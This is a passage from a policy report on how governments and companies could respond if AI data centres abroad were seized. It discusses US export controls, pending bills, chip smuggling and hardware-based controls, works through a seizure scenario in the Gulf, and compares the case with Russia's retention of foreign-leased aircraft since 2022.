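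Critics object that industry or politicians would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the existing arrangement is easier to capture, because a private warning from one company's chief executive to a cabinet secretary prompted the June shutdown. He is probably right, and automatic expiry would help against an official who abused the power. But 72 hours is too long to wait when a theft is in progress. The provider would have to suspend the suspect accounts itself within minutes, and the agency could then decide whether to keep them suspended.

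## Controls on AI chips already installed in data centres abroad

Once someone seizes a data centre, its owner may be unable to cut off anyone's access, so outside governments have to restrict whatever the site still needs. The United States is best placed to do this because almost all advanced AI chips depend on American technology. Until recently, its controls covered chip shipments but largely did not cover what happened after a lawful buyer had installed the chips. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the controls to some installed chips. The department wrote the rule with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad in mind, but parts of it would also apply to a seized site.

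### From fast chips to the people who use them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed the first broad controls in October 2022 to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. Exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that exceeded set limits on both its calculating speed and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. BIS normally refused these licences, so the rule was close to an embargo on such chips for the whole country. Nvidia responded by introducing a version of its A100 chip with slower links to other chips, which needed no licence.

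In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security dropped its test of link speed and added a test of who the buyer was. According to the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), since 17 November 2023 suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the company itself is elsewhere.

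Chinese companies could still rent AI chips abroad. The 2023 rule covered exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not make clear whether that included selling the entity time on chips in a third country. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, as new data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

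The Biden administration's last attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule, again set controls by country. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a licence requirement for every country, with exemptions for 18 allies and a cap on the chips that many other countries could receive. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. However, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, it warned in May 2025 that a data centre training models for Chinese companies was a sign of possible military use.

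In January 2026 BIS also began to judge licence applications for certain chips bound for China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May BIS had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China.

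### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a licence requirement for suppliers sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides, or will provide, a large volume of computing power to companies from the arms-embargoed countries or Macau. If a data centre starts doing this after the chips arrive, whoever makes the change, such as its owner or operator, needs the licence.

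BIS measures the volume in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is 12 million TPP for a single site or for linked sites that share work. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 processors. Nvidia's later Blackwell processors are faster, so about four racks of 72 would reach the limit.

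The new duty builds on existing export regulations, which treat a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as an "in-country transfer" that may need a licence, just as a shipment may. Under the rule, a change from a permitted use to serving the restricted companies is such a transfer, even if the chips stay where they are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that this binds whoever possesses the equipment, even if they had no part in importing it. Data centres that were already serving restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, for example in online shops.

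The rule's legal basis is uncertain. It departs from BIS's earlier advice on remote use, and BIS had asked Congress for a new statute to cover such use. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Congress never passed one, and questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. BIS also now maintains that the 2023 control always covered chips exported on a Chinese company's behalf, including when that company was to use more than half of a site's computing power remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past arrangements "contestable". A court could accept that changing a chip's use is a transfer but reject the claim that renting always was one.

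### How the rule could apply after a seizure

A seizer who rented the captured machines to a Russian or Chinese company would need a licence above the 12 million limit. The seizer would probably ignore this requirement, but the customer and anyone supplying the site could not safely ignore it. A separate, much older rule forbids people to use, service, finance or move a controlled item when they know that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. A single unlicensed transfer could therefore make it unlawful for a foreign engineer to repair the cluster. The rule could also apply to the lawful owner's engineers, so BIS would need to license their work to recover the site.

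The duty to investigate customers may matter more. A supplier has to obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. A militia that had driven out the compliance staff could hardly provide this information. The presumption would therefore stop lawful sales of covered chips, servers and related software almost automatically, even in a country where no licence is normally needed. It would not affect sales of pumps, transformers or ordinary cables.

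If chips need a licence because of the country they are in, seizing them may breach export rules at once. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that were already covered, and the November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In these five countries, no licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. An armed group that seized a data centre there from an American company would be a new end user and would not qualify for that exemption.

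The rule's main gap is that it does not cover someone who seizes a cluster for their own use in a country with no such requirement. If a local faction seized a site in France and ran an open-weight model there, it would serve no restricted company and the country rule would not apply. Adding the faction to the Entity List would block new supplies, but continuing to hold chips is not obviously a new transfer. BIS could close the gap by adding the taking of control without the owner's consent to the uses that need a licence. This change would affect only seized sites, and BIS would not have to guess which nationalities are dangerous.

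BIS can also send "is informed" letters when it sees a risk of the forbidden use. The *National Law Review*'s *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must tell recipients about the limits on later use, so a data centre's operator would at least know whom to inform.

### The four bills in Congress

Congress may soon provide a firmer legal basis. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland. The Remote Access Security Act was not among the three. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

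| Bill | Main effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern; restricts Chinese AI firms' remote access to advanced chips | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Orders Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defence bill |
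| MATCH Act | Tightens controls on chipmaking equipment, first through talks with allies and then by applying US rules abroad | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets Commerce license remote access to covered equipment when its use could seriously endanger US security or foreign policy | Passed the House; not law |

Reports differ on how long the AI OVERWATCH ban would last. Eastland says at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a revised text that would make it permanent. According to Kasanmascheff, the version that a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January would instead require the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain licences, and would allow Congress to block them.

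The Remote Access Security Act would be the most useful of the four after a seizure. It would let officials regulate a customer's use of a captured cluster directly, without having to argue that the chips had been transferred. The remote-access provisions in the AI OVERWATCH Act concern Chinese firms and would help only if one of them became the seizer's customer. The Chip Security Act could show that someone was removing chips from a captured site. The MATCH Act would work more slowly, by limiting China's ability to make chips that a seizer could buy instead of American ones. An earlier draft would have banned companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the current version would allow it with American permission.

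### What smuggling shows about the controls

Anyone who seized AI systems or computing power and was cut off from lawful suppliers would turn to smugglers, who have already moved chips on a large scale. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly. Criminal cases give firmer but much smaller figures. In December 2025 the Justice Department described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 processors within about seven months.

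Going by these numbers, a captured cluster would be hard to wear down by denying it parts. A cluster of 16,384 processors that lost 9 percent in a year would need about 1,500 replacements, or roughly 1 percent of the median estimate for 2024. A militia would have less money and fewer ports and front companies than China's buyers, but it would also need far fewer chips and could pay for them with income from the cluster.

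Enforcement has been slow even against a prominent suspect. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, was a major Nvidia customer. Lau and colleagues, citing The New York Times, write that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating it for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, and Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. A department spokesman said it had followed proper procedure. A seizure by force would be easier to detect than a false customs form, so officials could probably put the seizer on the list much sooner. Companies that later supplied the seizer would be as hard to find as any other smugglers.

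Smuggling also limits how far governments can rely on broad embargoes. A ban on sales to a whole country raises chip prices there, gives more people a reason to smuggle, and removes the lawful buyers who might have reported suspicious offers. But it also lets officials refuse a shipment without working out who is behind the buyer. BIS found it hard to trace ownership through chains of companies in Southeast Asia, so a country-wide licence requirement with exemptions for buyers it knows is a reasonable compromise. The November rule takes that approach for the five new countries.

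### Controls built into the hardware

Controls based on paperwork depend on people telling the truth about where chips are and who uses them. Engineers have proposed several ways to make the chips themselves provide evidence of this or stop working.

A location check measures how long a signal takes to travel to a chip and back. A trusted computer sends the chip a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within five milliseconds means the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the signal cannot travel faster than light.

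Another method, remote attestation, has the chip sign a report of the software it is running. A model's owner can then withhold the model's decryption key unless the report matches an approved configuration. With an expiring licence, the chip would slow down or stop unless it received a fresh signed permission every few weeks. Designers could also make chips exchange data at full speed only with an approved set of other chips, which would make a stolen cluster harder to reassemble elsewhere.

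| Control | What it could do to a seized cluster | What exists now | How it could fail or cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Reveal that chips have left the site | Nvidia software for tracking processors | Chips kept offline; copied keys; surveillance of lawful customers |
| Remote attestation | Keep protected models from loading | Security features on recent data-centre chips | Flaws in chip software; no effect on open-weight models |
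| Expiring licence | Stop the machines within weeks | Proposals and research | Stolen signing keys; tampering; wrongful or political shutdowns |
| Limits on links between chips | Reduce the value of dismantled equipment | Proposals and research | Tampering; repairs and upgrades become harder |

Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might be technically impossible. Eastland reports that on 30 November, three days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, Nvidia announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Such software may be enough for a company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia. Someone who seizes the chips has no such reason to cooperate, and could disconnect the machines or remove the software. The loss of tracking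 data would still suggest a problem, but the owner would already know about the seizure.

Location checks would also fail to detect most seizures, because a captured data centre stays where it was and its chips would go on reporting a permitted location. The checks would help only if the seizer dismantled the site and sold the equipment. This is a real possibility, since 16,384 processors sold at $20,000 each would bring in more than $300 million.

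The expiring licence would be the most effective control against someone who seized the chips, because it would work without suppliers, soldiers or the host state's cooperation. It would also be the most dangerous if misused. Anyone who controlled the signing keys could shut down hospitals, banks and government offices in many countries, and a thief who copied the keys could issue permissions to anyone. Nvidia publicly opposed kill switches in August 2025 for similar reasons, after Chinese regulators had questioned it about possible back doors in its chips. The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models gave foreign customers another reason to worry about American control of systems they rely on.

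The danger would be smaller if three organisations in different countries each held part of a key, with any two needed to issue a permission, and if chips slowed down for a month before stopping. Both changes would also give anyone who seized the chips more time. On balance, attestation is worth adopting now because it protects models and does not interfere with the owner's ordinary work. Expiring licences should wait until engineers have tested them against skilled attackers and governments have agreed who may withhold a permission.

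### Risks of building abroad

The most reliable time to protect a cluster is before it ships. An enemy can also disable a site abroad without seizing it, as the Iranian drone attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March showed. Companies still build abroad for the cheap electricity, local customers and willing investors.

The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have capped the loss from a single seizure, although the administration that wrote it was worried mostly about China. Under one of its programmes, a company could build data centres around the world with a single authorisation if it kept at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. The replacement for these limits relies much more on the nationality of the owner and customer. Officials can reasonably expect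 an operator with an American parent company to obey BIS, but they can't infer from its ownership whether the site could withstand an armed attack.

President Trump has recently raised the possibility of restricting American companies' data centres abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, although it is unclear what policy might follow. A general ban on these data centres would remove the risk of seizure for those companies, but it would leave much of the market to other companies. Foreign governments could turn to chips from China's Huawei, over which American suppliers have far less influence. BIS warned in 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risks violating its rules, but a government that expected to lose American supplies might accept that risk.

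Licence conditions could reduce the danger with fewer drawbacks. BIS could require an owner to keep most spare processors outside the host country, take deliveries in stages, and hold the encryption keys for valuable models elsewhere. It could also ask for an up-to-date list of serial numbers. Suppliers already have to report the product, quantity and end users each month for American recipients in the five new countries, so officials would have a fairly good inventory after a seizure. Some of these conditions would slow repairs in ordinary times, but that is a small drawback for a site that holds frontier models in an unstable region.

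### A worked example: a seized cluster in the Gulf

Suppose an American cloud company runs 16,384 H100 processors in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and an armed faction seizes the building with help from a few local officers. The government still controls the capital and the electricity grid. The faction wants to run an open-weight model for itself and rent out the remaining capacity.

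The United States has unusually specific export rules for the UAE. In July 2026 BIS raised the country's status, but it still requires a licence to send advanced chips there or transfer them within the country, except among approved organisations. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists the approved organisations as the UAE's government agencies, eight American companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, and, for 270 days, the Emirati firms G42 and Core42. According to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*, the exemption applies only if the recipient and all end users are on the list. The faction is not on it, so its takeover would probably count as an unlicensed transfer.

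But the approved agencies include the defence ministry and the armed forces. If the officers claimed to act for the military, a supplier might not know whether their order was lawful. If the UAE government had seized the cluster, it could argue that the transfer needed no licence. Officials can therefore use the list to judge a seizure quickly when an outsider takes the site, but it is less reliable when a faction captures an organisation already on it.

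In the first hours after a seizure, the cloud company would cancel the site's credentials, disconnect it from the company network and erase any protected models it could still reach. BIS would send is-informed letters to Nvidia and the makers of the servers and network equipment, forbidding shipments and technical support to that address without a licence. BIS should also pause new shipments of advanced chips to the whole country for a week or two while it establishes which agencies remain under lawful command. The pause should expire unless officials renew it.

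Electricity would matter more than any of this. The cluster would need more than 20 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts per processor including servers and cooling. The government could ask the grid operator to cut the supply, and the site would then run on generators until the fuel ran out, perhaps in a day or two. A cut might affect neighbouring users, so the operator would need to check what else was on the line. The government would lose this option if the faction also held the power station.

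In the first weeks, the Treasury would impose blocking sanctions on the faction's leaders and any companies selling access to the cluster. BIS would add the faction to the Entity List, along with the site's address rather than its lawful owner, to avoid penalising the owner. It would also give the cloud company's engineers a licence to recover and repair the equipment. Governments in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would need to apply similar restrictions, because companies there make memory, network equipment and power systems.

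The November rule would restrict the faction's most obvious customers less tightly than the Treasury's measures would. Its limit of about 750 H100s is less than 5 percent of the cluster, so the faction could rent up to that amount to a Chinese company without triggering the rule. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether BIS would add separate restricted customers together. A freeze on the faction would also affect small customers that used American banks or feared secondary sanctions. Officials should publish the serial numbers of the site's processors so that second-hand buyers could recognise them.

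The faction can return the cluster, so the government can negotiate for it and should state early that it will lift the restrictions on the site when the owner regains it intact. Penalties for the people who led the seizure could continue. The government should end the pause on chip shipments to the UAE's lawful agencies as soon as those agencies are clearly identifiable, because a longer pause would punish the authorities that the faction attacked.

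If the faction kept both the building and its electricity, the cluster would decline slowly over the following years. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 220 faults in processors and their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. That is 1.34 faults per 100 processors, or about 9 per 100 over a year. Many of those faults would not have destroyed the processor, so 9 percent is best treated as the maximum annual loss at a well-run site.

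If 91 percent of the chips survive each year, about 75 percent (0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91) still work after three years. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. At that pace, a quarter's sales double four times in three years, becoming 16 times as large. Relative to a quarter's sales, the cluster would therefore shrink to about 5 percent of its starting size (75 percent divided by 16).

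| Years after seizure | Processors still working | Quarterly chip sales, compared with the start | Cluster relative to quarterly sales, start = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,384 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 14,900 | 2.5 | 36 |
| 2 | 13,500 | 6.3 | 13 |
| 3 | 12,300 | 16 | 5 |

The estimate assumes that every recorded fault is permanent, that failures continue at the same rate, that the faction obtains no replacements and that chip sales keep growing as fast as they have since 2024. It depends far more on sales growth than on failures. The final figure would be 6 with no failures and about 3 with twice the failure rate, but it would be 19 if sales doubled only every 18 months. Stopping the faction from buying new generations of chips is therefore much more important than blocking every spare part.

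Skilled technicians greatly increase the number of usable machines. H100s normally sit in servers of eight. If processors failed at random and nobody moved working ones between servers, only about a tenth of the servers would still have all eight after three years. Keeping the surviving 75 percent of processors in use means continually combining good parts from broken machines, which takes people who know the equipment. Offering the owner's former engineers safe passage and paid work elsewhere may therefore degrade the cluster more than another round of listings. Heat, dust and poor cooling could also push failures well above Meta's rate.

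Even at 5 percent of its original relative size, the cluster could still do harm. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The surviving 12,300 processors could therefore run more than 750 copies at once, each serving many users. The faction could not compete in training frontier models, but it could run surveillance, propaganda or cyber attacks, and could download better open-weight models as developers published them. Repairs would become harder as Nvidia stopped making parts for the H100, although the faction could keep a smaller cluster running for years by dismantling the rest for parts.

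## Unlawfully kept hardware: Russia's leased aircraft since 2022

Nobody has held a large AI cluster for years without its suppliers, so any forecast of how one would decline is partly guesswork. There is a record for airliners, because since March 2022 Russian airlines have flown several hundred jets that belonged to foreign leasing companies, against the owners' demands and without lawful access to Western parts and repairs. Western governments banned supplies to the whole Russian aviation sector, and the United States also published a list of individual aircraft that nobody could refuel or repair without its permission.

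### How Russia kept the aircraft

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, its airlines were leasing 515 aircraft from foreign companies, according to an industry estimate in Vedomosti's *«Аэрофлоту» нужно $100 млн для завершения страхового урегулирования по бортам* (2026). The EU banned the supply of aircraft and parts to Russia from 26 February. The ban covered leasing, as A&L Goodbody's *European Union sanctions in response to Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* explains, and gave leasing companies until 28 March to end existing contracts.

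*Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher, 2025), a High Court judgment in London, describes what happened in those weeks. On 26 February AerCap, the world's largest aircraft lessor, asked Russian airlines to fly its jets to France, Spain or Ireland. It recovered some that were already abroad and others that flew to Turkey and Egypt in early March. On 5 March Russia's aviation agency advised airlines to stop flying foreign-registered leased jets abroad, where owners might have them detained. A Russian ban on exporting aircraft and engines took effect on 10 March.

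On 14 March President Putin signed a law that let the agency issue its own airworthiness certificates for these jets. Later rules allowed airlines to register a jet in Russia without the owner's consent or proof that the previous registry had removed it. The Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, forbids registration in two countries at once. But *Російський авіапарк розвалюється*, from the Ukrainian news site Главком, notes that the UN's aviation organisation cannot force Russia to return the aircraft.

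The transport minister, Vitaly Savelyev, told Russian senators on 22 March that the country had moved almost 800 aircraft to its own register and lost 78 abroad. The 800 probably included jets that Russian leasing companies owned but had registered elsewhere. Savelyev also said the West would not release any jet sent there for servicing, because "we took someone else's property". By June he denied that Russia had expropriated anything, since airlines were still paying rent in roubles into restricted accounts.

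The EU's ban helped cause the seizure that followed. Owners had about 30 days to get their jets out, but Russia closed the border within 12. A government that orders its companies to stop serving data centres in a hostile country should expect a similar seizure. It should therefore give owners a chance to remove or disable valuable equipment before it announces the order.

Pressure on the airlines could not have reversed the decision either. Tatiana Fileva, a shareholder in S7, Russia's largest private airline, told the Russian edition of *Forbes* that the government decided which aircraft left. S7 did return two Boeing 737 MAX jets, but Russia had already barred that model from flying, and the paperwork still took eight months.

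### Banning a sector and naming a machine

The EU's measures covered aircraft, parts, maintenance and insurance, and a separate regulation closed EU airspace and airports to Russian airlines. The United States required a licence to send Russia any American-made aircraft, or any foreign-made aircraft with more than 25 percent controlled American content, so some Airbus jets needed a licence too.

A safety decision by Bermuda grounded more aircraft than the United States ever listed. Russian operators had more than 700 aircraft on Bermuda's register. The Bermuda Civil Aviation Authority explained in its *International Sanctions Press Statement* (2022) that sanctions had restricted its oversight so much that it could no longer confidently approve these aircraft as airworthy. It suspended their certificates late on 12 March; for aircraft in the air, the suspension took effect on landing. Russia's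 new law, signed two days later, solved the problem within Russia but not in countries that rejected Russian certificates.

The American list relied on General Prohibition Ten, the rule that could also stop a foreign engineer from repairing a seized cluster. The rule applies to anyone in the world who knows that an item is linked to a breach of the export rules, but a supplier's knowledge is often hard to prove. On 18 March 2022 the Commerce Department named about 100 aircraft in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Identifies Aircraft Exported to Russia In Apparent Violation* (2022) and warned that servicing them could lead to fines or prison. This made knowledge easier to prove, because a fuel supplier in Istanbul, for example, could hardly claim to be unaware of the breach after the list was published.

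The entries gave each aircraft's operator, type, tail number and serial number, according to JD Supra. Russia was then moving aircraft to its own registry, which changes the tail number but not the manufacturer's serial number. Arnold & Porter counted 33 aircraft operated by Aeroflot, the state-controlled national airline, and one belonging to the billionaire Roman Abramovich. By August the list had grown to 183 aircraft (Export Compliance Daily, 2022). That month's additions included 25 foreign-made aircraft, the first on the list, which the department could include because they had American components.

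A list of machines is also easy to correct. Twelve days after the Commerce Department published its list, it removed 12 aircraft that it had authorised to return to owners in partner countries, according to Descartes' *Commerce Department Updates List Of Aircraft Exported To Russia In Apparent Violation*. The EU's sector ban offered Russia no comparable reward for returning aircraft, because the EU had imposed it over the invasion and would not have lifted it even if Russia had returned every leased jet.

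Even at 183 entries, the list covered fewer than half of the foreign-leased jets that remained in Russia. General Prohibition Ten depends on a breach of the export rules, so the department could list a jet that had flown into Russia without a licence, but apparently not one that had stayed there since before the controls began. The sector ban cut off parts for all the leased jets, because it did not depend on a breach or on identifying individual aircraft. But it also affected airlines that had kept nothing unlawfully, and passengers in remote regions who had no other practical way to travel.

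Between the two, the Commerce Department also issued denial orders against particular airlines, restricting their dealings in any goods under US export control. In the text reproduced by World Airline News, the department accuses Aeroflot, Utair and Azur Air of breaking the rules even on domestic flights, if the aircraft had entered Russia without a licence after 2 March.

Because all these measures were in force at the same time, nobody can cleanly separate their effects. The list and Bermuda's decision mainly made flights abroad risky, while the ban on parts has worn down the domestic fleet.

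### Four years without lawful parts

The decline has been slower than many people, including Putin, expected. In September 2022 he asked whether Russia could keep flying the jets for one, two or three years. Russian airlines carried 95 million passengers in 2022, against 111 million the year before. In November 2026 the transport ministry proposed letting airlines keep the aircraft until the end of 2028, according to Meduza's *Russia moves to let airlines keep flying foreign-leased planes they never returned* (2026).

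Russia had about 850 Boeing and Airbus commercial aircraft before the war, according to Главком. About 700 are still in use, according to *Санкції спрацювали, літаків не вистачає* by the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал. These counts may not use the same definitions, but if they are roughly right, Russia has lost about 150 aircraft, or 18 percent. The 78 that Savelyev said Russia had lost by 22 March 2022 could account for about half of that, so a few weeks of repossession abroad may have removed about as many aircraft as years of denying Russia parts.

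Counting aircraft in the fleet hides how many stand idle. In June 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant found that the 11 largest airlines were not using 130 of their 673 aircraft, or 19 percent, when about 10 percent is normal in summer. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's *У росіян "став" кожен п’ятий авіалайнер* gives the details:

| Airline | Aircraft | Not in use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroflot group | 351 | 37 | 11% |
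| Other large airlines | 322 | 93 | 29% |
| of which S7 | 104 | 33 | 32% |
| of which Nordwind | 27 | 12 | 44% |
| of which Ural Airlines | 51 | 10 | 20% |

The Aeroflot group, which has about half the aircraft, is therefore close to normal. The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026) attributes the difference between airlines largely to the age of their jets, because those with more of the newest Western models have struggled most to find engines and parts. Of S7's 33 idle aircraft, 32 are Airbus A320neos, and Ural Airlines is using none of its eight A321neos.

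The dismantling is due partly to sanctions and partly to a worldwide shortage of engines and parts for these models. Companies in Europe and America are also dismantling nearly new ones. According to *В Европе запускают каннибализацию Airbus A320neo и Boeing 737 MAX* (2026), a single A320neo yields 1,200 to 1,400 reusable parts, and a firm in Arizona stripped two that were three and four years old. Unlike S7, a lawful airline with grounded neos can at least join the queue for repairs.

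Russian airlines also strip some jets to repair others, though nobody seems to have published a reliable count. In October 2025, Russia's aviation agency listed 47 of 1,135 aircraft as withdrawn from service, and some of these are probably used for parts. Long-haul jets are in worse condition than the overall fleet. The Finnish report *Viranomaiset myöntävät*, from Verkkouutiset, cites a February 2026 Kommersant count in which fewer than 60 of 93 were flying. In 2022, the transport ministry had expected that the number would not fall to 52 until 2030.

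Smugglers supply much of the rest. RFE/RL's *Russia Dusts Off Ukrainian-Designed, Soviet-Era Passenger Jets As Sanctions Bite* describes a network of companies that buys parts for Russia and notes that Aeroflot has sent Airbus jets to Tehran for maintenance. In February 2025 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of three people linked to an Ohio company on charges of exporting parts worth $2 million to Russia. That is less than $3,000 for each Western jet still in use, so the case can account for only a tiny part of the trade.

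Whole aircraft are much harder to smuggle than parts. Russia planned to build 127 airliners from 2023 to 2025, but its airlines received only 13 and have begun to revive mothballed Soviet designs. Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (October 2026) reported that Russia had asked to hire Vietnamese jets with crews and maintenance. Vietnam's main airline flies only Boeings and Airbuses, so agreeing would expose it to American secondary sanctions. Ethiopia had already refused a similar request because of that risk. The threat of sanctions seems to deter airlines that need Boeing and Airbus, but it does much less to deter small dealers in parts, who can close one company and open another.

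The safety record has worsened, though the available figures may overstate the decline. Russian inspectors grounded more than 480 aircraft at some point between 2023 and 2025 until airlines had fixed their faults, according to the Finnish broadcaster MTV Uutiset's *Kyllä, me väärensimme*. Groundings can also mean that the inspectors are doing their job. More worryingly, the head of the inspectors, Vladimir Kovalsky, described falsified maintenance and the routine approval of defective aircraft. 24 Канал reports more than 800 malfunctions from January to November 2025, against just over 200 in 2024. Some of that rise may reflect closer attention from journalists and monitoring channels, and the count includes faults on Russian-made jets.

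The United States has begun to loosen its aircraft controls slightly. It has let Boeing work again with Belavia, the national airline of Belarus, according to UA.News' *Russia has extended the right of airlines not to return Boeing*. Belarus had been under the same controls as Russia since March 2022. Because the two countries are close allies, lawful deliveries to Belarus could open another route for parts into Russia.

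### Who paid for the aircraft

By the end of 2025, owners had settled their claims over 204 of the 407 foreign-leased jets left in Russia. Vedomosti's *Авиакомпании в 2025 году завершили страховое урегулирование по 50 самолетам* (2026) reports 145 settlements in 2023, nine in 2024 and 50 in 2025. In a typical deal, the owner dropped its claims in return for a payment, and a Russian state company took ownership of the jet and leased it back to the airline. In 2023 Russia set aside almost 297 billion roubles from its national wealth fund for deals covering 162 aircraft, 101 of them in Aeroflot's fleet.

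AerCap received $1.3 billion from six such settlements. Butcher found that the Russian side had negotiated from a very strong position and that these were the largest sums it would pay. Once settled, a jet is no longer on two registers and can fly to countries that still admit Russian airlines. The owners recovered part of their money, and Russia got clean title to aircraft it had kept by force of law. Governments that allow such deals after a seizure of AI hardware would likewise let the seizer buy clean title for part of what the owner lost. That may be the best outcome available to the owner, but future seizers would learn from it that the penalty for seizing hardware is having to pay for it later.

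Owners also claimed on their insurance. The London case covered 147 aircraft and 16 engines insured for more than $4.5 billion, according to the High Court of England and Wales' summary, *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025). The owners' "war risks" policies covered seizure by a government, and their "all risks" policies covered most other losses. The insurers therefore disagreed over whether the airlines had chosen to keep the jets or the Russian state had forced them to. On 11 June 2025, Mr Justice Butcher ruled that the owners had lost the aircraft on 10 March 2022, when the export ban took effect, and that the war-risks insurers had to pay. He also held that Western sanctions did not prevent them from paying.

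AerCap won just over $1 billion, about half of what it had sought under its all-risks cover (Claims Journal, *War Risks Insurers Win Bid to Appeal UK Ruling on Jets Lost*, 2026). In March 2026 the Court of Appeal let the insurers challenge the ruling, including its finding that the aircraft were a total loss, according to the barristers' chambers 7KBW. In May, two of those insurers, Chubb and Fidelis, failed to recover about $340 million in a separate case (Corry, *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London*, 2026).

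A company that owns a data centre abroad could face the same argument. One insurer may be liable if a local partner locks the company out, and another if the host government forbids it to remove its chips. The company should settle in advance which policy covers each case, because AerCap waited more than three years for its judgment.

### How far aircraft resemble AI chips

Both kinds of hardware keep working after the owner loses them, and both need outside support to keep working well.

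| Need | Airliner | AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Certified components, above all engines | Processors, network equipment, pumps and other cooling parts |
| Upkeep | Approved workshops and complete maintenance records | Engineers who can find faults; updates to firmware, the built-in software that runs each device |
| Permission | Airworthiness certificate; overflight and landing rights | None to run the machines |
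| Income | Passengers and cargo, at home and abroad | Remote customers, through a network connection |

The comparison fails first on safety. An airline can't fly with a part that might break, and foreign regulators reject components without a traceable history. A cluster can run on second-hand parts of unknown origin, because when a processor fails, the operator restarts the job on another one. Stripping machines for parts also works better in a data centre, where thousands of processors are identical, than in a fleet of many different aircraft models. Cutting off certified parts would therefore hurt someone who seized chips less than it has hurt S7.

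A ban on new supplies would hurt someone who seized chips far more than it hurts Russia, because a seized cluster soon falls behind newer chips. An old A320 still carries as many passengers as it did when new, so Russia loses mainly growth and fuel efficiency.

Owners recovered many of their jets because airliners have to land, and some were in countries willing to hold them. A seized data centre stays in the seizer's territory and can earn money abroad without sending out anything a court could detain. The closest equivalent to losing landing rights would be losing network connections and customers. Foreign network operators could refuse the site's traffic, but a seizer can disguise where a service runs far more easily than an airline can disguise a jet.

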